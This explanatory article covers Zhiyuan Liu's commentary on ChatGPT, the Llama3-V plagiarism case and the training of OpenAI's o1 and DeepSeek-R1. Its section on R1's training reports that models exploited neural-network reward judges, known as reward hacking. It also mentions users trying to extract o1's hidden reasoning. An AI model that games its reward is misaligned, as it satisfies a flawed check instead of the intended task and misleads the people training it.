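# Zhiyuan Liu's public commentary on ChatGPT and the progress of large language models

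## Who Zhiyuan Liu is, where he writes, and how he responded to ChatGPT

Zhiyuan Liu (刘知远) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and co-founder and chief scientist of ModelBest (面壁智能), a company that develops large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers then adapt it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Liu comments on these models on the Chinese sites Weibo and Zhihu, and in talks, interviews and papers.

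### Career, company and platforms

Liu earned his doctorate at Tsinghua in 2011 and stayed on, first as a postdoctoral fellow. His Tsinghua biography, dated June 30, 2023, lists more than 200 papers, over 33,000 citations and a place on *MIT Technology Review*'s list of Chinese innovators under 35. It gives his fields as language processing and large pre-trained models. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and Liu worked on it well before the public took an interest. According to labindex's *Zhiyuan Liu (刘知远)*, an unsigned directory page, he led the development of two early models, CPM-1 and CPM-2, and became a full professor in 2025.

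ModelBest grew out of Tsinghua's language-processing laboratory in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its main products are the MiniCPM models, which run on phones, cars and other devices without needing a data center. Zhidongxi (智东西) reported in *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026) that the company raised more than 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, that its valuation passed 20 billion yuan, and that it took the first formal step toward a stock-market listing in China on August 12.

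Weibo is a microblogging site for short public posts, which are usually quick reactions with at most a sentence or two of reasons. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site, the largest in China according to *Zhihu raises curtain on large language model Luca* (Fan, 2023). Specialists there write signed answers that can be as long as an essay, and readers vote on them. A Zhihu answer has room for an argument and appears beside competing answers, so it is better evidence of a considered view than a Weibo post.

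Zhihu is also an investor in Liu's company, ModelBest. Dou (2024), in *Model Best's CEO Quits as Tech Chief at Quora-Like Zhihu*, reported that Zhihu became an angel investor in April 2023. A few months later Li Dahai, Zhihu's chief technology officer, became ModelBest's chief executive. Li held both posts until June 2024, when he gave up the Zhihu post but remained a director there. In May 2023 the two companies jointly launched a language model, Luca, which Fan described as a potential rival to ChatGPT. From that spring on, Liu was competing with OpenAI as well as studying its work, and his Zhihu posts appeared on the site of an investor in his company.

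### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had 100 million active users within two months. Yan (颜), Gao (高) and colleagues noted in *基座模型训练中的数据与模型架构* (2023) that OpenAI did not publish its method. Outside accounts therefore rely on what the company had disclosed about earlier models. *The Social Opportunities and Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, by Chen, Liu and Sun, is one such account. Chen Huimin works at Tsinghua's journalism school, and Sun Maosong is a senior language-processing researcher in Liu's department.

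Pre-training comes first. The model reads a text from left to right and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ it is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token adds nothing to this sum if the model gave it a probability of one, and about 4.6, using natural logarithms, if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the next token in the text.

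Those answers are imperfect. Chen and colleagues point out that several Chinese words for "university" would be correct in the sentence "Tsinghua University is one of the best universities in China", but the training accepts only the one in the text. They argue that each example on its own trains the model poorly, but hundreds of millions of them together bring it close to an excellent command of language.

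GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model on which ChatGPT builds, had 175 billion parameters. Google's BERT, from 2018, had 340 million in its larger version and was trained to guess a hidden word in the middle of a sentence from the words on both sides. BERT's method suits classification and reading comprehension, while GPT's suits writing. GPT's method also makes a prediction at every word instead of one per text, so the model learns more in the same number of training steps. Chen and colleagues credit this for how well the GPT series scaled up.

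A model that continues a text fluently does not necessarily do what a user asks. Instruction tuning reduces this problem by training the model on instructions paired with good answers, such as a request for a modern poem about spring and love followed by a poem that fits. The tuned model can still repeat prejudices from its pre-training text, so OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators score or rank the model's answers for being helpful, harmless and honest, and further training uses these judgments to adjust the model's parameters toward the kind of answers people prefer.

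### Why it unsettled language-processing researchers

ChatGPT made an established way of building dialogue systems obsolete. Zhou Ming, a startup founder who had worked on Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice, described the old method at a March 2023 roundtable that NetEase (网易) republished in *和大模型创业者聊一聊* (2026). A typical chatbot stored questions and answers. It found the stored question closest to the user's and returned the matching answer with small changes, so it failed when nobody had foreseen the question. Zhou's test case was a request for a restaurant near Microsoft's offices for a friend who likes Sichuan food. Earlier chatbots could not tell what the user wanted, while ChatGPT recommended a suitable place. ChatGPT also kept track of earlier turns in the conversation.

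The shock extended beyond chatbots. Older methods needed hundreds or thousands of labeled examples for each task, such as sorting news stories or translating. GPT-3 could do a translation task given three examples in its prompt, and to some degree given a description alone. ChatGPT then made this generality available to the public. Che (车), Yang (杨) and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT 调研报告*, an internal report from the Harbin Institute of Technology, wrote that ChatGPT had shown people a possible path to solving the core problem of their field.

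OpenAI, which had found the path, had stopped sharing its models. Huang Minlie, a Tsinghua computer scientist at the same roundtable, attributed OpenAI's lead to paying customers' requests, which gave it data for improving its models, and to a data team that aligned the models with human instructions and values. With open models, Huang said, each company improved its own copy and outsiders never saw the later versions. Chinese researchers were also studying ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not officially offer in mainland China, according to Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* (February 2023).

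Zhou did not think everyone needed a model as large as ChatGPT, which he put at 175 billion parameters. He said a model with a billion parameters might do about as well on a one-step job, such as judging whether a review is favorable. Small models later became the core business of Liu's company.

### Liu's documented response

No Zhihu answer, Weibo post or press interview in which Liu discusses ChatGPT between December 2022 and the end of 2023 has come to light, though some may well exist. The available evidence is his paper with Chen and Sun, which they submitted to a Chinese computing journal in August 2023, revised in February 2024 and published that year. Chen chose the topic and wrote the text. Liu and Sun helped to plan it, advised and revised, and Liu was the corresponding author. The paper is therefore good evidence of the positions Liu was willing to put his name to, but not of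 how he would have expressed them himself. The byline gives his Tsinghua department as his only affiliation.

Chen and colleagues saw ChatGPT's generality as new, along with its ability to follow instructions and human norms. They call it an important milestone toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Their evidence is largely exam results. ChatGPT earned between a B and a B-minus on the final of an MBA course at the Wharton School and reached the passing threshold of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because later in the paper they name law and medicine as fields where such models are especially apt to state falsehoods.

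They write only briefly about what China lacked. Short-term progress, they say, depends on stronger base models and better data, where China still had "a certain gap" with other countries. They want faster research on base models, more investment in data and clearer rules for handling it, so that China can soon have a model at ChatGPT's level under its own control. Liu returned to the subject of China's position in 2024, in a much more personal tone.

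They leave several research questions open. One is whether the next advance will come from combining two old traditions in their field. The empiricist tradition, which produced ChatGPT, learns from data, while the rationalist tradition gives a machine explicit rules and knowledge. They expect the combination to matter in the long run but do not say how to build it. Another question is how to train models on records of what people do, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had learned mainly from static text and images. A third is reliability. They note that OpenAI spent six months on the safety and reliability of GPT-4 after its training ended in August 2022. In a course proposal for Tsinghua's Zhili College (致理书院), Liu wrote that the theoretical basis of pre-trained models still held many challenging problems. The proposal is undated, but it lists 45,000 citations for him, which places it after the biography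 of June 2023.

### Opportunities, risks and governance

Most of the paper concerns society. For individuals, Chen and colleagues expect a general assistant that gathers and condenses information on request, which they think could narrow the gap between people who are good at finding information and those who are not. For science, they foresee help with reading the literature, forming hypotheses and simulating social behavior. They cite an experiment by Stanford and Google researchers in which 25 simulated characters, each driven by a language model, spread news and organized group activities.

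They predict that industry will have two layers, with a few large internet companies owning base models and many specialized firms combining access to those models with their own data. ModelBest has since taken a different approach, with open models small enough to run on a customer's own device. The fourth opportunity is in government, where officials could use the models to process paperwork, answer the public, monitor opinion abroad, produce material for foreign audiences, and simulate the effects of policies and propaganda before trying them.

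The first group of risks is false and harmful text, which the models make easy to produce. The second concerns the distribution of power. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19 percent. They add that computing power and data are expensive, so the gains may go to those who already have both. The third group covers copyright, privacy, academic honesty and legal liability.

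The last risk they list is to what they call ideological security. They fear that the leading models, most of which American organizations had trained largely on English text, will carry over biases from that text or from deliberate tampering. They cite research that found models tended to associate Muslims with violence, and other work that found factual and political errors about China. They also worry that foreign services will collect Chinese users' data and that hostile governments will flood public debate with falsehoods. Their account is lopsided, because their fourth opportunity presents China's own use of language models to shape opinion abroad as a benefit.

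The authors oppose bans. They regard the prohibitions of early 2023 as a temporary reaction by institutions that could not yet judge the risks, and they prefer to guide the technology with both law and engineering. They want technologists to draft rules with ethicists and lawyers. They also propose tests for ethical and ideological risk, constraints built into the models, and systems that detect and block malicious attacks. The proposals are general, and the paper does not specify a test or a threshold. Its list of risks also omits the possibility that people lose control of a highly capable system, even though the authors treat AGI as a serious prospect.

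### How Tsinghua colleagues responded

Others at Tsinghua were blunter about the distance to OpenAI. Dong (东) wrote in *ChatGLM*, a set of slides from July 2023, that ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed that "our" research on large models was still a generation behind. Tang (2023) used the same sentence in *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*. Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang belonged to the university's Knowledge Engineering Group, which built the GLM models with the startup Zhipu AI. "Our" could mean either the group or Chinese research as a whole, but both readings are harsher than "a certain gap".

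The difference arises partly because Dong and Tang were presenting a model they had built to catch up. Their group had released the open model ChatGLM-6B on March 14, 2023, the day GPT-4 appeared, and Dong counted three million downloads by late June. Dong's remedies included longer training and better data, close to what Chen and colleagues recommend for the short term. The two camps also worked together to some extent. Dong's acknowledgments name the Tsinghua language-processing laboratory, from which ModelBest had come.

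*Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says* (Jin, 2023) reports an interview with Sun, Liu's co-author. Sun said that ChatGPT's launch had widened China's gap and that six months of pursuit had narrowed it somewhat, without any qualitative change. He thought basic science was the decisive factor, because nobody yet understood how ChatGPT worked, and he advised Chinese developers to concentrate on applications in particular industries. The joint paper emphasizes base models and data instead, so Sun's interview doesn't show what Liu thought.

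Zhang Bo, the honorary dean of Tsinghua's AI institute, shared Sun's concern. Wenhui Daily (文汇报), in *浪潮翻涌，握住未来发展“金钥匙”* (2023), reported his speech at that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Zhang saw ChatGPT as a step toward AGI because it could handle many tasks in any domain. He had also asked it for the lyrics of Tsinghua's school song, and it made them up. He typed in the real lyrics, but when he asked again later, it made them up again.

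## The Llama3-V plagiarism case and the gap between China and the United States

Liu's most detailed comments on China's standing in AI date from June 2024, after a team that included two Stanford students released a model almost identical to one of ModelBest's. He responded on Zhihu, and reporters then asked him about the case and China's progress.

### How the case unfolded

On May 29, 2024, three young developers announced Llama3-V, a multimodal model that takes images as well as text. Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg were computer science undergraduates at Stanford, and Mustafa Aljadery came from the University of Southern California. They said the model rivaled GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for interpreting images, and could be trained for under $500. The announcement quickly drew more than 300,000 views, according to Global Times' *Stanford AI project team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese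 model* (2024).

A user called pzc163 on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, then complained that the project "is stealing a lot of academic work" from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. ModelBest and Tsinghua had already released this model with open weights, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. The Llama3-V team at first replied that their work was older and that they had reused only a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. A copy of the MiniCPM model's documentation, Proginn's *MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2_5 [端侧可用]* (2024), is evidence against the claim that their work was older, because it includes news entries about the model from May 23 and May 28.

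On June 2, Sharma and Garg admitted that "our architecture is very similar", according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. They apologized on X on June 3 (June 4 in China). In *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model*, Zhu and Zhao (2024) quoted Sharma as saying that Aljadery had written the code while he and Garg helped with promotion. Sharma added that he and Garg had asked Aljadery for the training code but had not heard back.

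Headlines about a "Stanford team" exaggerated the university's role. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote that he knew nothing about the project and that a few undergraduates seemed to have done it. He also praised the open-source work of Tsinghua's language-processing group, Yicai reported.

### Why the evidence persuaded people

The two projects had the same model structure and nearly the same code, with some variables renamed. This alone proved little about how the Llama3-V team made its model. ModelBest had released its code under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets others copy and modify it if they keep the required notices. The more serious suspicion was that the team had taken ModelBest's trained parameters (weights) and done little or no training itself.

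TechNode reported that Llama3-V's tokenizer contained special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. This contradicted the Llama3-V team's claim that it had borrowed the tokenizer from an earlier ModelBest project.

A comparison of the weights was stronger evidence. IT Services Circle, in *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, reported that the differences between the two sets followed a bell curve centered near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. In other words, each Llama3-V weight was roughly

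ModelBest's weight + ε, where ε ~ N(0, 0.0014²)

Both models build on Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, so some of their weights would have been close anyway. But separate training runs on different data would be unlikely to produce differences that look like random noise. A simpler explanation is that somebody copied the weights and added a little noise, which would make the files differ without changing the answers much. Java Tech Enthusiast's *Did Stanford’s Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?* describes an experiment in which adding such noise to ModelBest's weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

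The best-known evidence came from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, texts written in ink during China's Warring States period (475–221 BC). ModelBest's researchers had scanned slips, labeled them character by character, and trained their model to read them, but had not published this data. Someone rebuilding the model from the public code would therefore have had no way to teach it this skill, which copying the weights would have transferred even if the copier didn't know it was there.

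Llama3-V could read the slips too, and it made similar mistakes. Java Tech Enthusiast gives the results for 1,000 images:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Both models gave the same answer | about 870 |
| Llama3-V was wrong | 236 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 was wrong | 194 |
| Both were wrong | 182 |

If the errors had been unrelated, both models would have failed on only about 46 images (0.236 × 0.194 × 1,000). Some overlap is natural, because a faded character is hard for any model, but the matching wrong answers are harder to explain. At least one model was wrong on 248 images (236 + 194 − 182), so both were right on the other 752. That leaves about 118 images on which both models gave the same wrong answer. Two models trained separately could have misread those characters in many different ways.

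These figures come from blog summaries, and the test relied on unpublished images, so outsiders could not easily repeat it. The weights were easier to check because anyone who had downloaded both models could compare them. In their apology, Sharma and Garg took responsibility for failing to verify that the work was original, but they did not say that anyone had copied the weights.

### What Liu wrote on Zhihu

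Liu had answered on Zhihu by June 4. According to a Chinese blog post, *斯坦福AI团队抄袭中国大模型,公开道歉了……*, he described the reading of bamboo slips as an "easter egg" (彩蛋), a hidden extra that the developers had built into the model. He said that the feature was experimental and that the training images came from recent scans. He told the state news agency Xinhua that his group was "quite sure" the team had plagiarized its results.

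Liu objected to the Llama3-V team presenting ModelBest's work as their own. According to Global Times' *China runs to be one of top global players in AI model* (2024), he wrote on Zhihu that AI develops quickly because people around the world share algorithms, data and models. In his view, this sharing depends on people complying with open-source licenses, trusting other contributors and respecting earlier work, and the Llama3-V team had seriously undermined that foundation. He also noted that his own team had built on Llama 3, so his objection could not have been to reuse itself.

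Liu said that two of the three students were only undergraduates with "a long journey ahead", and that it would be "a great virtue" if they admitted their mistakes and made amends. TechNode attributes these words to a conversation with a Yicai reporter, so they may not come from the Zhihu answer.

### How far behind Liu thought China was

English-language reports differ on the comparison Liu made. In Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, which draws on Xinhua's reporting, he sees a "significant gap" between China's research and "the world's top level". TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model* has much of the same text, but there the gap is with the United States. Zhu and Zhao are more specific, reporting that he said China still trailed top projects such as GPT-4 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, but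 had grown in a decade from a "nobody" into a key driver of innovation.

In his original Chinese answer on Zhihu, which Chinese outlets widely reprinted, Liu wrote of a significant gap with top international work such as Sora and GPT-4. So Zhu and Zhao's version is close to what he wrote, and TMTPost's is wrong. Later that month, he told Global Times that the gap with "the most advanced levels internationally" was getting smaller. In a Chinese interview, he referred to the gap with "advanced technology levels" (先进技术水平) and again did not name a country.

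Liu did think the leaders were in the United States, since Sora and GPT-4 are both American. But he was comparing China with the best systems, not with American research as a whole. China could be well behind OpenAI's best systems and still be level with most American laboratories, and TMTPost's wording hides that possibility.

In the Global Times interview of June 20, Liu compared Chinese AI to a plateau. He said the country had built a high base in data, technology and applications but had not reached the peak, because the United States had introduced several of the key technologies behind the past decade's progress. Zeng Guoyang, ModelBest's chief technology officer and a former student of Liu's, however, told the same newspaper that neither country was simply ahead and that each kept chasing the other. After DeepSeek's rise, Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concluded that Chinese models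 seemed to have caught up or even pulled ahead.

As evidence of China's growing role, Liu said that Chinese teams often made about half of the top ten trending open models on Hugging Face. That ranking measures attention to open models and leaves out closed systems such as GPT-4, which Liu placed in the lead.

Liu also thought that well-known American universities still received more recognition than Chinese teams did. The two models were nearly identical, but Lucas Beyer, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that MiniCPM had received far less attention, including from him, and suggested that its Chinese origin was the main reason. Origin was not the only difference, though. The Llama3-V team had also advertised a training cost of under $500, which would have attracted attention anyway. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 had also been noticed. Liu said it spent about a week on Hugging Face's trending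 list and that the series had around 370,000 downloads.

### The "lithography machine" for models

Liu's criticism of Chinese AI development was sharper in the Chinese edition of Global Times. In *98年“AI天才”、面壁智能CTO曾国洋* (June 22, 2024), 杨, 胡 and 王 report that he called the repeated development of foundation models in China wasteful and a case of following the crowd. A foundation model is a large general model that developers adapt for many uses. The English edition had reported that at least 130 Chinese companies were working on large models, 78 of them on general ones.

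Liu wanted China to build what he called a "lithography machine" for large models (大模型光刻机), a platform for manufacturing high-quality models. Lithography machines print the circuits on computer chips, and China depends on foreign suppliers for the most advanced machines. Liu said China understood the science behind them, but he thought the root of the problem was that it had done less well at turning that knowledge into complete systems and platforms. He saw the same weakness in China's AI.

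Liu cited the size of OpenAI's teams as evidence. The company listed hundreds of contributors to ChatGPT, but Sora, which appeared in February 2024, had a core team of only 13. Liu inferred that OpenAI had automated the groundwork its programmers and scientists had done earlier, so a small group could now build on it. He warned that if China was content to reproduce ChatGPT, it would never be able to make a Sora or a GPT-4o, the multimodal model OpenAI had released in May.

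The numbers do not support that inference, because a list of contributors can include everyone who helped, while a "core team" by definition leaves out people in supporting roles. The engineers who ran OpenAI's computers or prepared its data may have been essential to Sora without belonging to the 13. The products also differed, since ChatGPT was a public service and Sora at that point was a video model that OpenAI had demonstrated but not released to the public.

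Even if a fair count showed that the Sora team was smaller, it wouldn't show why. The team could have saved labor without any automation by reusing code and data that colleagues had prepared by hand. A better test would compare the total hours that OpenAI spent on similar models over several years, including the work of its shared infrastructure teams, but Liu gave no such figures.

His advice could still be sound, since good shared tools spare engineers from repeating work. The harder problem is who would build and own the platform. OpenAI's tools are private, and if each of the 78 companies built its own version, they would duplicate work in a new way. In the published interview, Liu does not say whether the platform should belong to the state, one company or an open-source community. He had a commercial interest in the subject, because ModelBest competes by making small models efficiently.

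The comparison with lithography is also weak because American-led export controls, a large part of why China lacks the best chipmaking equipment, limit its supply of advanced AI chips too. Better organization might help Chinese developers use the chips they have, but it would not remove the shortage. Liu concentrates on the part of the problem that Chinese researchers could fix themselves.

### The case as propaganda

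Chinese state media drew much broader lessons from the affair. The Xinhua-based report in Shine said the case showed that the United States, though ahead in AI overall, was "far from omnipotent". It blamed Silicon Valley for a culture of faking success and brought up Elizabeth Holmes, the Stanford dropout convicted of fraud over her blood-testing company. *American AI plagiarism shows the importance of IP protection* (Se, 2024), published by the state broadcaster CGTN, used the case to argue for intellectual property protection.

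Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) collected objections to this coverage. Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said that official media were trying to make propaganda out of the case, although the Chinese model was itself built on American architecture. He added that borrowing went in both directions and was normal as long as people credited their sources.

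Liu told Global Times on June 20 that the case was an isolated incident and did not deserve extended discussion, and he mentioned the support his team had received from American researchers. He did not treat two undergraduates as representatives of American research. But he also showed some national pride and used official language in the interview. He called the case a window on the creativity of China's open models, and he praised the "community of shared future for mankind", a slogan of Chinese foreign policy, as a philosophy for open source. When the Global Times reporters met him and ModelBest's chief executive, Li Dahai, at the Beijing conference that month, both men tried to play the affair down.

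## OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Liu's reading of them

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with scores similar to o1's, and published much of its method.

### What changed with o1

Researchers already knew that a language model solves harder problems if the prompt asks it to think step by step. OpenAI trained o1 to reason this way. According to Paper Notes' *OpenAI o1*, the company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to try different strategies, recognize mistakes and refine its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. RLHF, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, works this way too.

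The other change was that o1's answers improved with more computation at the time of answering, whereas developers had mostly improved earlier models by using more computation in pre-training. Paper Notes lists o1 at 74.4 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students, with one attempt at each problem. When o1 used 64 times the computation to make 64 attempts at each problem, and its most common answer counted, the score rose about nine points to 83.3 percent.

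OpenAI did not disclose o1's reward, training data or size, or a recipe that others could follow. It also kept the full reasoning text from users. Several people said that OpenAI had threatened to ban them for trying to make o1 reveal it, according to Jiqizhixin's *OpenAI o1式思维链,开源模型也可以有,成功案例来了* (2024). Developers nonetheless announced their own versions within three or four days, such as Martin Bowling's Llamaberry, which also relied on step-by-step reasoning.

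Other teams took a shortcut called distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, called this practice widespread and often undisclosed. Their group, based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trained a model on o1's answers and reported that it outperformed o1-preview, the early version. Distillation can give a model some of o1's ability without showing the team how OpenAI produced it.

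### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The team trained one of them, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. They gave it no worked examples of reasoning because they suspected that human examples would limit what it could discover.

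The team used simple rules to set the rewards. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem it ran the model's code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for separating its reasoning from its answer, but nothing checked whether the reasoning was sound. The team avoided using a neural network as the judge because a model in training can learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking.

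For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared them with one another. An answer with reward rᵢ received the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers somewhat more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, so GRPO saves a lot of memory and computation by not using one.

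If all 16 answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on a base model that already solves hard problems sometimes. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no worked examples, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its base model, V3-Base, had seen a great deal of mathematical reasoning during pre-training. Some of the web pages in V3-Base's data also contained answers from OpenAI's models, though the team says it did not add such material on purpose.

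Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. Both the score and the answer length jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, so part of the gain came from their decision. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in the model's reasoning, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment". They kept that phrase, though Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that they cut back on such humanlike descriptions after comments from peer reviewers at *Nature*.

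R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one chain of reasoning. To make R1, the team first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in one language. Next they had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones, and trained on those along with general material such as writing tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning added neural networks that scored helpfulness and safety. The team used these preference scores only in the final 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because using them for more steps led to reward hacking.

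These stages made R1 much more useful as an assistant but only slightly better at mathematics. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6. On AIME, an early version of R1 fell to 59.0 percent, and the finished model reached 79.8, only about two points above R1-Zero.

Finally, the team distilled R1 into smaller models by training them on its answers. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that one of these, with 32 billion parameters, beat o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, on AIME. The table gives scores for one attempt per problem.

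| Model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero before reinforcement learning | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (same base, conventional training) | 39.2% |
| R1-Zero after reinforcement learning | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% |
| R1 distilled into a 32-billion-parameter model | 72.6% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% |
| o1, score listed by Paper Notes | 74.4% |
| o1, version of December 2024 | 79.2% |

The 2024 test has 30 problems, and R1 led the December version of o1 by less than a fifth of one problem, so the two models were level in mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, o1 led with 75.7 percent to R1's 71.5 percent.

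### The search for Liu's view

Liu is not known to have discussed o1 or R1 in any Zhihu answer, Weibo post, talk or interview. No known transcript or press report confirms that he took part in the China Computer Federation's online discussion of DeepSeek in early February 2025.

A reading of R1 by an unnamed associate professor at Tsinghua is known only from undated summaries on BestHub, a site that condenses other people's articles. One is Open Source Linux's *How DeepSeek R1 Uses Large‑Scale Reinforcement Learning to Replicate OpenAI o1*. Another, which Data Thinking Notes posted under almost the same title, seems to condense the same text. A third, BestHub's *How DeepSeek R1 Replicates OpenAI o1 Using Large‑Scale Reinforcement Learning*, mentions the densing law, Liu and colleagues' claim about how quickly models become more efficient. Liu could therefore be the author, but a colleague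 could also have cited the law. The text is evidence of how someone at Tsinghua saw R1, but it cannot count as a statement by Liu.

The professor thought that DeepSeek had faithfully reproduced o1's reasoning ability and was probably the first team to do so with pure reinforcement learning. The scores support the claim about ability. But OpenAI had not published its method, so outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had rediscovered it or found another way to get the same results. "Pure reinforcement learning" describes R1-Zero better than R1, which learned from examples at two stages.

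The professor also credited DeepSeek with extending strong reasoning beyond mathematics and code to tasks such as writing. Guo and colleagues are more cautious, describing how to scale up reinforcement learning for such tasks as an open problem. Where no reliable automatic check existed, they relied on human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. Even in software engineering, where programs can check the work, the tests ran too slowly for large-scale training. R1 solved 49.2 percent of the problems on a standard software engineering benchmark, compared with 42.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

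According to Data Thinking Notes, the professor faulted OpenAI for keeping o1's method secret and charging a prohibitive price. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that without a norm of sharing much of the training process, it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks. Price matters more for reasoning models than for earlier ones because users pay for the long chain of reasoning as well as the answer. At a lower price, they can afford more attempts.

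Open Source Linux reports that the professor compared R1's effect with that of ChatGPT in early 2023, because R1 let people around the world experience this kind of reasoning for themselves. The professor added that people should judge its importance realistically. By user numbers, the comparison is fair, or even modest. Li (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* that DeepSeek gained more than 100 million users in seven days, while ChatGPT took two months to reach that number. But DeepSeek had an easier start, because the public had already learned from ChatGPT what a chatbot was for.

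### What other Chinese experts concluded

R1 also reopened the argument over computing power. The unnamed Tsinghua professor held that better algorithms could make up for a shortage of hardware. Li Guojie, a senior Chinese computer scientist, went further in his essay. He said DeepSeek had destroyed the superstitions that AI could only be developed with huge computing power and investment, and that an advantage in chip manufacturing meant dominance in AI. In his view, Chinese technology companies had gone from chasing the leaders to rewriting the rules.

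Participants in a closed-door discussion in January 2025 were less triumphant. They thought that DeepSeek probably had few chips, since it had not bought any in breach of the rules, and they called American use of chips extravagant. In Geopolitechs' translation, *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, they attribute the company's success to its focus on one goal, for which it gave up other directions, including multimodal models, and put commercial returns second. The notes on Rentry (2025) also record a view that China needed several leading laboratories to explore ideas that could beat OpenAI.

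ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, pointed out that a partnership with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could give DeepSeek's researchers orders of magnitude more computing power, and called this a potentially enormous gain. If so, chips were still holding DeepSeek back, even though R1 showed that a team with limited hardware could match o1.

Kai-Fu Lee, the head of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, called R1 China's own "ChatGPT moment" in a Bloomberg interview that NetEase (网易) republished. He said that a shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek to innovate, and that its operating costs might be only 2 percent of the $7 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. The comparison is weak evidence about the cost of training a reasoning model, because OpenAI's total included many other expenses, such as running ChatGPT. Lee also had a commercial interest, since 01.AI had just launched a platform that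 helps companies deploy DeepSeek's models. His stronger point, reported by DIGITIMES, was that DeepSeek had narrowed the gap with the United States by working out how to train a reasoning model and publishing the method.

### The gap between China and the United States after R1

In June 2024, Liu said that China was significantly behind systems such as GPT-4 and Sora but was catching up. No statement by him about the gap after R1's release has been found, so it is unknown whether the model changed his estimate.

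R1 appeared four months after o1-preview and about a month after the version of o1 that it matched on AIME. Those intervals understate OpenAI's lead, because the company was already preparing o3, o1's successor. *On DeepSeek’s r1*, a review written soon after the release, rated R1 slightly below o1 and further below o3. It also argued that R1's much lower price could make it the better choice even where its answers were slightly worse.

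A year later, OpenAI published an assessment of the competition. According to NetEase's account, OpenAI believed that American models were still ahead, particularly in science and complex reasoning. It thought that Chinese companies had made real progress on price and adoption, and that computing power was China's true bottleneck. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with the companies it was assessing.

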